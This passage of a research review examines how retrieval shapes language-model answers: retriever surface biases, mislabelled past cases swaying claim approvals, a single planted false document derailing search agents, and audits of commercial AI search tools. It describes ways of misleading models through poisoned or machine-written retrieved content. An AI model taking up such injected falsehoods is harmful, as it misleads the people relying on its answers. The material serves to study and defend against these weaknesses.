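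Simple rephrasing looked best. It cut the average measure of bias by 54%, compared with 20% to 30% for the other methods. But that measure was a t-statistic, which divides the average gap between two scores by its standard error:

t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √n)

The t-statistic can fall because the average score gap shrinks or because the gaps vary more from pair to pair. With 200 pairs, an average gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give a t of 5.7. If rephrasing doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 2.8, even though the retriever still favors the same documents by the same average amount.

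Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured how closely scores followed each surface feature. Rephrasing weakened the link with document length by 10%, but it more than doubled the link with repetition and made the initially weak link with the answer's position almost five times as strong. They infer that much of the apparent improvement was noise. Results on documents that combined several biases support this, since Contriever chose the document with the answer 0.8% of the time both before and after rephrasing.

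Hypothetical passages helped more, but not reliably. They roughly halved the link with length, but every method strengthened the link with repetition. On the combined test, HyDE raised one retriever, CoCoDR, from 2% to 20%. The best variant reached 26%, but its model had trained on the article containing the answer, an advantage it would often lack in practice. The other two retrievers reported for this test never scored above about 5%.

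Hypothetical passages also put the model's own guess into the query. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of HyDE that averages the embeddings of the guess and the original text, giving them equal weight. On a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, this raised recall in the top five results from 27% to 37%. Recall was 40% when the generated passage included a statement that the reference evidence supported, and 23% when it didn't. The 27% baseline covers all the claims, so those in the second group may just be harder to search for. Even so, the method seems to help most when the model can already produce some of the evidence, and a wrong or outdated guess could plausibly steer the search towards passages that agree with it.

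### From rankings to answers

The findings on search-by-answer bias, the preference for machine-written text, and surface biases after rewriting all concern scores or rankings, so they don't show that answers change. A model can ignore a poor passage, and the passages on either side of the cutoff may support the same answer.

A large change in ranking can have a small effect on the output. In Yoon and colleagues' Wikipedia test, HyDE raised recall by more than 10 percentage points, but the F1 score for the final verdicts rose only from 53.1 to 55.6 out of 100.

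In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added to each set 20 machine-written pages designed to rank well. By the end, two-thirds of the pages and about 80% of the top ten results were machine-written, yet accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. An operator who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss that most of the sources had changed. The experiment doesn't cleanly test whether retrievers prefer machine-written text, because the added pages contained correct answers more often than the originals (67% against 52%).

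A model answers less accurately when its only document is badly chosen. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document containing the answer, it answered 94% of questions correctly. When they gave it the document that retrievers preferred, which lacked the answer, it did about as well as with no document. They then added a false answer to the preferred document. Retrievers still preferred it every time, and GPT-4o did worse than with no document.

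*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) changed the retriever and measured the slant of answers to questions that, unlike those above, have more than one acceptable answer. Some questions asked for a person, such as a famous athlete, and either a man or a woman would do. Others asked the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. The scale runs from −1 (always men or liberal views) to 1 (always women or conservative views).

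The researchers retrained a small embedding model to retrieve more documents about women or with conservative views, producing 120 versions. They connected 40 of these to six language models, which made 240 systems. Each system retrieved one document per question. The results roughly followed a straight line:

system bias = s × embedder bias + model bias + error

Here s is the language model's sensitivity to what it reads. All six models were sensitive on the gender questions and less so on the political ones.

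The biases of the language model and the embedder can offset each other. Without documents, Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.57 on the gender questions, a lean towards men. Its answers balanced when it was paired with an embedder that scored 0.32, so a neutral embedder would have left them leaning towards men. The biases can also add up. Llama 3.1 8B went from −0.52 by itself to −0.62 with the original embedder, which also leaned towards men. Retraining the embedder couldn't balance Qwen 2 7B's political answers, because the model had a strong liberal lean and the documents had too little effect on its answers.

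The straight-line relationship is more convincing than the formula's explanation of its starting point. On political questions, Llama 405B scored −0.81 by itself, yet an embedder scoring just 0.04 was enough to balance it. Sensitivity times 0.04 can't cancel −0.81, so the error term must account for most of the difference. The prompts may explain this, because the model was told to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it had a document, but only to choose the best answer when it didn't. Political slant is also difficult to measure. The model that labelled the documents agreed with human judges 60% of the time, though the judges agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

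Picking a document at random from the top eight, instead of always using the first, barely changed the slant because most of the eight leaned the same way. Retraining reduced the slant more, and most of the models lost little accuracy on other search tasks.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a retriever's preferences can change which side an answer takes, but it comes from systems that read one document and reply with a name or a choice between two statements. A model that reads ten passages may find both sides, and a forced choice can't show whether it would have mentioned both. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits Kim and colleagues with discovering the linear relationship, but notes that retraining is expensive and that the method is hard to extend to systems that retrieve several passages.

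## Experiments that change the evidence and observe the conclusion

In a paired intervention, researchers run the same system on the same question twice, change one part of the evidence between runs, and compare the conclusions. This is more selective than retraining a retriever, as Kim and colleagues did, because retraining changes many rankings at once. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so researchers repeat each version or test many questions and compare the averages.

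### Past cases in refund and claims decisions

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to systems that decide refund, warranty and insurance claims. These systems give the model a written policy, a new request and a few similar past cases. Each past case has a fact sheet and a label recording the decision (APPROVE or DENY). The researchers changed the labels and the facts separately to find out which affected the model's decision.

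In one test, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request could be decided either way. With no past cases to consult, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six runs. The researchers then added three past cases that were nearly identical to the request but that the policy would reject, including one in which the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the refund when these cases were labeled DENY, and approved it all six times when they were labeled APPROVE.

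The full experiment covered 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Label on the three past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No label | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 percentage points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. Approval rose under all nine policies.

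The facts had the opposite effect. With the labels removed, DeepSeek approved fewer requests after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading cases that deserved denial. In the hot-water example, it refused the refund all six times when the unlabelled cases described much worse problems, such as a rental with no running water. One of its stated reasons was that the guest's problem was a minor inconvenience. The model may be using the stronger cases to work out what the request lacks, or those cases may raise its standard for approval. The effect was about the same size whether human annotators favored approving or denying the request, so that comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

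Yao and colleagues repeated the swaps on three Claude and three GPT models. Labels moved the decisions of Claude Haiku 5.5 by 28 points, GPT-6 Luna by 23 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 11. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. They also detected none in GPT-6.1 Sol with the original cases, but with a second set its decisions moved 8 points away from the labels. Unlabelled facts moved all six models' decisions in the same direction as DeepSeek's, by 13 to 41 points, so deleting the recorded decisions wouldn't make past cases neutral, even for the largest models. Individual decisions can also change when the average effect is near zero. With the second set of cases, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

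Warning the model helped only partly. In a separate run, DeepSeek's label effect was 39.0 points without a warning. It fell to 21.8 points when the instructions said that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria. A more direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1 points.

The researchers also let a keyword search choose the cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored label moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, or 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. They detected no shift for Opus or Sol. In another test, cases written for a different request under the same policy produced a label effect of only 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A retriever that finds the most similar cases may therefore also expose the model most to errors in their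 labels.

These figures don't show how often a wrong label would change an ordinary claim, because the researchers selected close calls. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in 25% to 75% of four trial decisions. But the effect isn't confined to the most evenly balanced requests. Four trials give only a rough estimate, and in 34 further decisions per request, the approval rate fell outside that range for 41 of the 65. The label effect on those 41 was at least as large as on the rest (41.5 points, against 35.1).

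The selection also complicates comparisons between models, since a close call for DeepSeek may be easy for another model. Without past cases, Sol agreed with the human annotators in 95% of decisions, which might explain why labels didn't affect its decisions. But unlabelled facts changed Sol's approval rate by 27 to 41 points, so these requests can't all have been easy for it.

A paired edit can also mislead if the model reacts to the new wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends checking that an edit has a larger effect than a harmless rewording. Yao and colleagues' label swap is fairly safe from this objection because it changes one word per case, but their fact swap is more open to it because it replaces up to five fields. The second set of cases partly addresses this because it changes only the facts relevant to the criterion in doubt. With that set, the effect of changing the facts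 fell from 23.8 points to 12.1 for DeepSeek and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but it persisted in all six Claude and GPT models.

### One false document in a searchable collection

*DRNoise* (2026) tests how changing the document collection affects an agent that does its own searching. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate entries and shipping records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The altered collection keeps all of these documents and adds one short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication.

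| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

These are drops of 66 to 88 points. In most of the new errors, the model gave the false document's answer. The models switched to that answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved with the original collection. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% of the original tasks, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it was more robust.

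The agents failed even though they could retrieve the true records. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of them in all 100 altered tasks. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers put all the records and the false document in its prompt, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, compared with 12 of 100 when it had to search. Stopping early probably explains many of the failures, but not all. In two of the three searches that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

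*DRNoise* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to refute a false claim, and before each one it has a probability s of accepting the claim and stopping. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, then

probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of four searches, it gives the false answer 59% of the time. It could still score perfectly on the original collection, where nothing causes it to stop early. Allowing it more searches wouldn't help, because it stops before it uses them.

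Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer against the evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two other instructions raised it to 67 and 64, but they specifically warned about summaries that state an answer directly, which is the trap used in the experiment. An operator usually wouldn't know in advance what form a misleading document would take. Even when the source was an anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer in 54% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 84% for a trade review and 83% for an official audit report.

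The size of these drops depends on the experiment's design, in which the false answer is stated directly but the agent must piece together the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report stating the true answer, GPT-5.4 scored 63 instead of 12. The result is most relevant to collections where raw records contradict a confident summary, as could happen with company files or inspection reports. It is less relevant to questions that many reliable documents answer directly.

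### How far models rely on the evidence they receive

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, left out the search and altered a single statement in a fixed passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They tested fifteen systems, first asking each question without any passage. This let them separate answers that the passage had spoiled from answers that the model would have got wrong anyway:

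misleading rate = correct answers replaced by the planted one ÷ questions answered correctly with no passage

Each model was tested separately under two instructions. Under the strict one, it had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. Under the soft one, it could overrule the documents with its own knowledge. In one example, a model had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" and then read a passage altered to support "Uncharted". It kept its answer under the soft instruction and changed it under the strict one.

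On the TriviaQA trivia questions, the average misleading rates were:

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models accessed through an API | 22% | 10% |
| Four small open models | 37% | 25% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48% | 38% |

The differences between groups are only a rough guide because each model's rate covers the questions it could answer unaided. The effect of the instruction is better supported, since the strict version gave a higher rate for every system on all three general question sets, with average gaps of 10.9 to 13.5 points. Human reviewers judged that 88% of 1,000 sampled edits met every criterion, such as whether the altered passage supported the planted answer. Leaving out the edits that failed made the gap slightly larger.

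A developer who tells a model to answer only from the retrieved documents is using something close to the strict instruction. This should raise faithfulness scores, since the answer will match the passages, but it also removes a defense against bad retrieval. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the strict instruction increased harmful changes by 14.0 and 9.7 points. The researchers did not detect a matching increase in cases where an accurate passage corrected a model's mistake.

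The contrast with *DRNoise* suggests that a model is better at rejecting a false claim when its prompt also contains contrary evidence. GPT-5.4 rejected most false claims when it had all the true records, whereas Zhou and colleagues' edit replaced the true statement, so the model had to rely largely on memory. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, a model is more likely to accept whatever the retriever finds if the retriever misses the opposing evidence.

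### How early findings steer a search

An agent's early findings can change what it looks for next. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with invented facts, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer ahead of the one that supported the right answer made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to tell. When the researchers supplied all the relevant documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

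An agent that sees only short extracts has to choose what to open, which gives the ranking more influence. In 58 trials, Claude Opus 5 saw the wrong answer first but also opened the document supporting the right one, and it never adopted the wrong answer. When it didn't open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. The setting was severe, however, with documents of about 17 words and only three actions for searching and reading.

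A user's suggestion can also change what a search finds. When a user proposed a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, accuracy fell by 42 to 44 points for two GPT-5.6 models, largely because their searches returned less opposing evidence. Part of this effect may be mechanical, since a query containing the suggested name will match documents that mention it. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

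Opening more opposing documents did not always make agents more accurate. When instructed to look for evidence against its current answer, MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate while opening hardly any more of them. The number of opposing documents an agent opens is therefore an unreliable measure of whether it has considered the other side.

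Even the timing of results can matter. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) varied which results an agent received first, then delivered the rest, so every version ended with the same original documents. The arrival order still changed how often the agent searched again, by up to 14.7 points, and sometimes changed what it searched for.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured the influence of single documents by deleting one that an agent had read and replaying the search from that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent never learned whose party to look up.

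Across 23,322 such deletions, a document's effect on the rest of the search was almost uncorrelated with its usefulness when read alone (−0.026). About 36% of the documents helped the search without improving an answer by themselves. The agent used a small model and could search only four times, so the percentage may not hold for stronger agents. But an audit that checks only whether a missed document answers the question would overlook this effect and dismiss documents like the Lingle passage as irrelevant.

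### Estimating what the whole pool supports

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the documents read by a deep research agent as a biased sample. In each round, the agent writes a query, selects a document from the ranked results, and continues or stops. What it has already read affects each choice, so a supportive first document can lead to similar queries, more supportive documents and an early stop.

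The researchers demonstrated part of this loop with Open Deep Research, a public agent. Each pair of runs began with the same query and used the same random draws, but one run's ranking favored documents supporting a claim and the other's favored documents opposing it. By the fourth round, the two runs had issued different queries in 64% of pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75%. The ranking could affect the selections directly, but could affect the queries only by changing what the agent had read.

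To measure the resulting bias, the researchers fix a candidate pool and give every document a score from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). They then compare two averages:

- The **pool average** covers every document in the pool, and is what the audit tries to estimate.
- The **Opened Mean** covers only the documents that the agent read.

Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. It then uses the documents that the agent read to correct those predictions:

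raw estimate = average prediction + (1 ÷ K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)]

The sum runs over the documents read. N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. For each document read, p is the probability that the agent would select it in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. Dividing by p gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to select, because they represent similar documents that it usually passes over. Dividing by s likewise gives more weight to documents read in rounds that many searches never reach.

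Suppose a pool contains four studies of whether later school start times improve grades. Two support the claim (+1) and two oppose it (−1), so the pool average is 0. The agent reads one study, with a 40% chance of selecting each supporting study and a 10% chance of selecting each opposing one. The prediction for every study is 0.2, which is wrong for all four.

If the agent reads a supporting study, the prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The correction is 0.8 ÷ (4 × 0.4) = 0.5, and the raw estimate is 0.7. If it reads an opposing study, the error is −1.2, the correction is −1.2 ÷ (4 × 0.1) = −3, and the raw estimate is −2.8.

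| Study read | Chance | Opened Mean | Raw estimate | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 80% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 20% | −1 | −2.8 | −1 |
| Average over many searches | | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |

The raw estimate is right on average, even though the predictions were wrong. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the logged probabilities are correct, every document has some chance of selection and every round has some chance of taking place. But the estimate can still be far off in any one search. Here it misses by 1.12 on average, which is worse than the Opened Mean's 1, and one of its values, −2.8, isn't a possible score.

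CESS therefore keeps only part of the correction and cuts off impossible values:

CESS = average prediction + λ × (raw estimate − average prediction), limited to the range −1 to 1

The last column of the table uses λ = 0.5. The result is no longer right on average, but its typical error is only 0.56. In practice, the researchers choose λ using separate questions.

### How well the correction worked

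The main test used MS2, a collection of medical studies grouped by the review question they address. The researchers ran two language models on 200 questions. The pools held 3,169 studies in total, and each search had four rounds. The researchers also used PERSPECTRUM, a set of claims with documents that support or undermine them. The table shows the average error in estimating the pool average, on the scale from −1 to 1.

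| Estimate | MS2, four rounds | PERSPECTRUM, public agent, two selections | PERSPECTRUM, up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.573 | 0.411 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.420 |
| Same guess for every question | 0.273 | – | 0.279 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 | 0.310 |

CESS had a smaller error than the Opened Mean in all three tests, by 9% on MS2 and 60% with the public agent. Most of the improvement with the public agent came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 before the agent read anything. CESS reduced it only to 0.229. In the ten-round test, guessing the average of the tuning questions every time did better than CESS. So did mixing that guess with the Opened Mean, which had an error of 0.243. CESS also gave the wrong overall direction (for, against or neutral) in 52% of the ten-round estimates, compared with 42% for the Opened Mean.

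The evidence is stronger for the method's other aim, making the estimate depend less on the order of the results. The researchers measured how much each estimate changed when they ranked the same pool with supporting documents first and then with opposing documents first. With CESS, the change fell from 0.245 to 0.148 on MS2 and from 0.585 to 0.075 with the public agent. An estimate can also change less because it ignores the documents read, so they compared CESS with a simpler method at settings where both had the same error. CESS depended less on order in 10 of 28 comparisons, with no detectable difference in the other 18. At settings where both depended equally on order, CESS had a smaller error in 3 comparisons and a larger error in 10.

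Removing the selection probabilities from the ten-round calculation barely changed the error (0.307 without them, 0.310 with them), but it increased the dependence on order from 0.16 to 0.43. The probability correction therefore offsets the ranking, as intended, but any gain in accuracy depends heavily on how good the predictions are.

These tests also used deliberately slanted rankings. An ordinary retriever doesn't sort documents by their conclusions, so the bias an auditor would need to correct may be smaller, and its cause would be harder to identify.

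### Why correcting an estimate doesn't measure the search's effect

CESS estimates what the pool supports. Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't also use it to compare two search methods by applying it to both and subtracting one result from the other.

In the school example, suppose a second search method has the opposite preference, with a 40% chance of selecting each opposing study and a 10% chance of selecting each supporting one. The Opened Mean averages 0.6 for the first method and −0.6 for the second, so changing the method moves the average evidence read by 1.2, more than half the scale. But the raw estimate averages 0 for both methods because they search the same pool, so the correction removes the difference the auditor wanted to measure.

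The theorem generalizes this. If an estimator gives the pool average in expectation under every search method, the expected difference between any two methods is zero, so the estimator can't measure a real difference in what they lead the agent to read. Readers could therefore mistake a stable corrected estimate for proof that the ranking didn't matter, even when the agent had read very different documents.

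Measuring the effect of a search method requires a paired intervention. For each of 200 MS2 questions, the researchers ran four versions of the search, varying how documents were chosen (by the agent or at random) and when the search stopped (when the agent decided or after exactly ten rounds). With two models and three repetitions, this made 4,800 runs. Comparing the Opened Means shows the separate effects of selecting and stopping and whether they reinforce each other.

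The effect of letting the agent select was moderately consistent across repetitions (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was much less consistent (about 0.10). Three repetitions are therefore too few to show how stopping affected any particular question, though it could still matter on average. The difference between two CESS estimates was a poor substitute for the measured selection effect, since the two correlated at only 0.24 and 0.27. The theorem covers the raw estimate, but CESS limits the correction, which lets some influence of the search method back in. This may explain why the correlations weren't closer to zero.

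A paired intervention needs control of the search and enough money to run it repeatedly. CESS can work from a single run, but it needs a known pool and a log of selection probabilities. An ordinary top-k retriever has no useful probabilities to log, because it always returns the same chunks for the same query and the rest have no chance of being selected. Here, Xiao and colleagues replace the single estimate with a range that allows for any possible score among the unreachable documents. In a simulation where the search could reach only 3.6% of the pool, this range always contained the true average, but it covered about 96% of the scale.

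To get a useful estimate, an operator would have to add some randomness to the selection, as the researchers did when they replaced the public agent's search tool. Outsiders who study one-sidedness in commercial products can't do that. The audit also can't detect that a line of argument is missing from the whole pool, because the pool average omits it too, which is a reason to probe separately for missing topics. Every document counts equally unless the auditor sets other weights in advance, so by default a weak study influences the pool average as much as a strong one.

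### From the evidence read to the written answer

*Search Shapes Conclusions* defines its "evidential conclusion" as the average direction of a set of documents, and doesn't score the conclusions of the agents' reports. An agent that read four supporting documents and one opposing document could still write a balanced report, or disregard all five and rely on its training.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how one-sided documents affect models' answers to 210 controversial questions. They added accurate documents that argued for only one side, until these made up an average of 19% of the documents on each topic. A separate model then classified each answer as for, against or neutral. Although the added documents were accurate, they shifted the answers of all four tested models towards the side they argued for, and adding more of them increased the shift.

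Models' conclusions also follow the evidence only loosely. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models an average of nine web passages on each of 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The models' answers agreed with the majority of the passages only 68% to 73% of the time, so an auditor who knew only which answer most passages supported would often predict the model's answer wrongly.

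Counting documents also misses the effect of repetition. When all the passages opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single passage changed 70% to 76% of answers, while different passages changed 63% to 68%. An average that counts each document once would treat five copies of one argument as five pieces of evidence, and the models seem to make a similar mistake. Xiao and colleagues' framework lets an auditor give duplicates less weight, but that would correct only the estimate, because the model would still receive the copies.

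Asking a model which evidence mattered is a poor substitute for removing evidence and observing the answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the passage whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model named that passage correctly for 26% of the 200 questions tested.

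## Observation of deployed search assistants and research tools

In the experiments in the previous sections, researchers controlled the documents, the search or both. Outsiders who study a public product such as ChatGPT or Perplexity control only the question. They can record the answer and the pages it cites, then ask again later to see what changes. They usually can't see the product's search queries, the pages it retrieved but didn't cite, or the rules it used to rank pages.

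A missing source is hard to interpret. Suppose an answer about a drug cites five favorable studies but not a well-known critical one. The search may have missed the critical study, the model may have read it and disregarded it, or the model may have used it without citing it. The reader sees the same answer in each case. An audit can therefore show that a product's answers are one-sided, or that its sources have changed, but not whether the retriever or the model is responsible.

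### Retrieved pages and cited pages

Some companies disclose partial search logs to developers who use their models through an API. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these logs with the citations in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models listed a median of ten websites per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite nearly everything they read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed uncited pages from the logs. One sign is that 7% of the models' citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. The measured gap between reading and citing therefore depends partly on what each company discloses.

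OpenAI's API later provided more information. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search, 651 questions about American home internet service and repeated them on 11 days. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. Every page it cited was in its search results. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first but 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

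The data also included 90 days of earlier answers to the same questions. How often a page appeared in the repeated searches, and how often it ranked in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. The page's own features, such as its length and how closely it matched the questions, explained 2.8%. This is unusually direct evidence from a commercial service that the search step largely determines which sources a reader sees, although some link is inevitable because the model can't cite a page that it didn't retrieve.

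The model also influences the search, because it writes the queries. When the model would have recommended a brand from memory, it put that brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. The order in which it reads pages also affects which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas skipped the search and gave it the same eight pages in different orders. It cited a page in 60% of answers when that page came first and 43% when it came last.

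Outsiders can't recover the missing pages by entering the question into an ordinary search engine. Google's top 50 results for GPT-5.4 nano's own queries lacked 97% of the pages that the model retrieved.

### Coverage, credibility and political leaning

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI and traditional search. The researchers ran 55,936 queries, based largely on topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the first page of traditional results listed 10.3. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came only from AI engines, 38% came from both kinds of engine and the remaining quarter came only from Google or Bing.

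The 37% figure doesn't show that any one AI engine searches more widely, because it compares the combined results of six AI products with those of two traditional ones. It also counts a website as unique to AI search even if Google listed it on the second page of results.

The AI engines' sources were no more credible overall, according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets. Gemini scored lowest, largely because 41% of its citations in this analysis were to Wikipedia, which the service rates slightly below the midpoint of its scale. Gemini's result therefore depends heavily on that one rating.

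All eight engines, including Google and Bing, cited sources that leaned left on average. About 6% of the websites Gemini cited were far left. Grok's citations averaged exactly neutral in only 16% of its answers, the lowest share among the AI engines. Because the traditional engines leaned the same way, the cause could be the choice of questions, the pages available online or the ratings themselves. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the citations that users see, so they can't separate the retriever's influence from the model's. The ratings also describe publishers, so a citation can count as left-leaning even when it supports an undisputed fact.

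### Machine-written sources

The retriever experiments did not measure how often public AI search tools cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

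The true share may be higher. Pangram correctly identified all 200 human-written texts in a test, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

Machine-written pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These shares are probably underestimates, because the totals seem to include unreadable pages. All four products answered the same questions, so the differences must come from the products, but the audit doesn't show whether their retrievers or their models are responsible. It also doesn't show that any product favors machine-written text, because that would require knowing how much of the relevant material on the web is machine-written. A product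 that chose from that material at random might cite just as much machine-written text.

### One-sided answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited whole answers rather than just their sources. They put 303 questions to nine public configurations of search and deep research tools and reported results as of August 27, 2025. For the 168 questions on debated subjects, they counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for each side.

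| Tool | One-sided answers | Relevant statements unsupported by any listed source | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 ordinary search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

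Deep research gave fewer one-sided answers than ordinary search for both GPT-5 (55% versus 70%) and Perplexity (63% versus 83%). More searching may have found more opposing evidence, but the answers were also longer. GPT-5's averaged 142 statements with deep research and 35 without, and a longer answer has more chances to include the one opposing statement it needs to count as balanced. The test is also crude. It counts an answer with 100 statements for one side and one for the other as balanced, and one with only neutral statements as one-sided.

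Many of the questions also invite a one-sided answer. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a direct reply would list reasons why it can't. In one example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. The wording might have skewed the search, as when Xiao and Yu's agents found less opposing evidence after a user suggested an answer. Or the model might have found evidence for both sides and written what the user seemed to want. *DeepTRACE* evaluates only the finished answer and its listed sources, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

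The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable than those for one-sidedness. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). The default judge was GPT-5, and GPT-5's own deep research tool received the best scores.

### Open search and curated evidence

Testing the same claims under different retrieval conditions gives a better idea of what retrieval contributes. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 6,100 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Models with web search first judged each claim using whatever they found online, then judged it again with six summaries from a database of PolitiFact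 articles added to the prompt.

The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and the summaries added another 0.16. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, search added 0.35 and the summaries 0.24. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with search on than off, but gained 0.60 from the summaries. It included a link in only 14 of its fact-checks, so it may have made little use of search.

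DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it. The experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, because a model could score well by copying PolitiFact's verdict without weighing any evidence. Each summary ended with that verdict, which was also the correct answer for scoring, and the database search found the right summary for 98% of claims.

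The gain from adding the summaries came from the evidence supplied, because nothing else about the model changed. But the gain doesn't show why open search did worse. GPT-4o Search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its fact-checks. In the rest, it may have failed to find the article, or found it and cited something else.

### Asking the same question again

An auditor who asks each question only once can mistake random variation for a lasting feature of the product. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) measured this variation by sending 100 queries to Google's AI Overviews three times a day on six days in July 2026. It found that the responses to two identical requests on the same day shared only about two-thirds of their cited pages.

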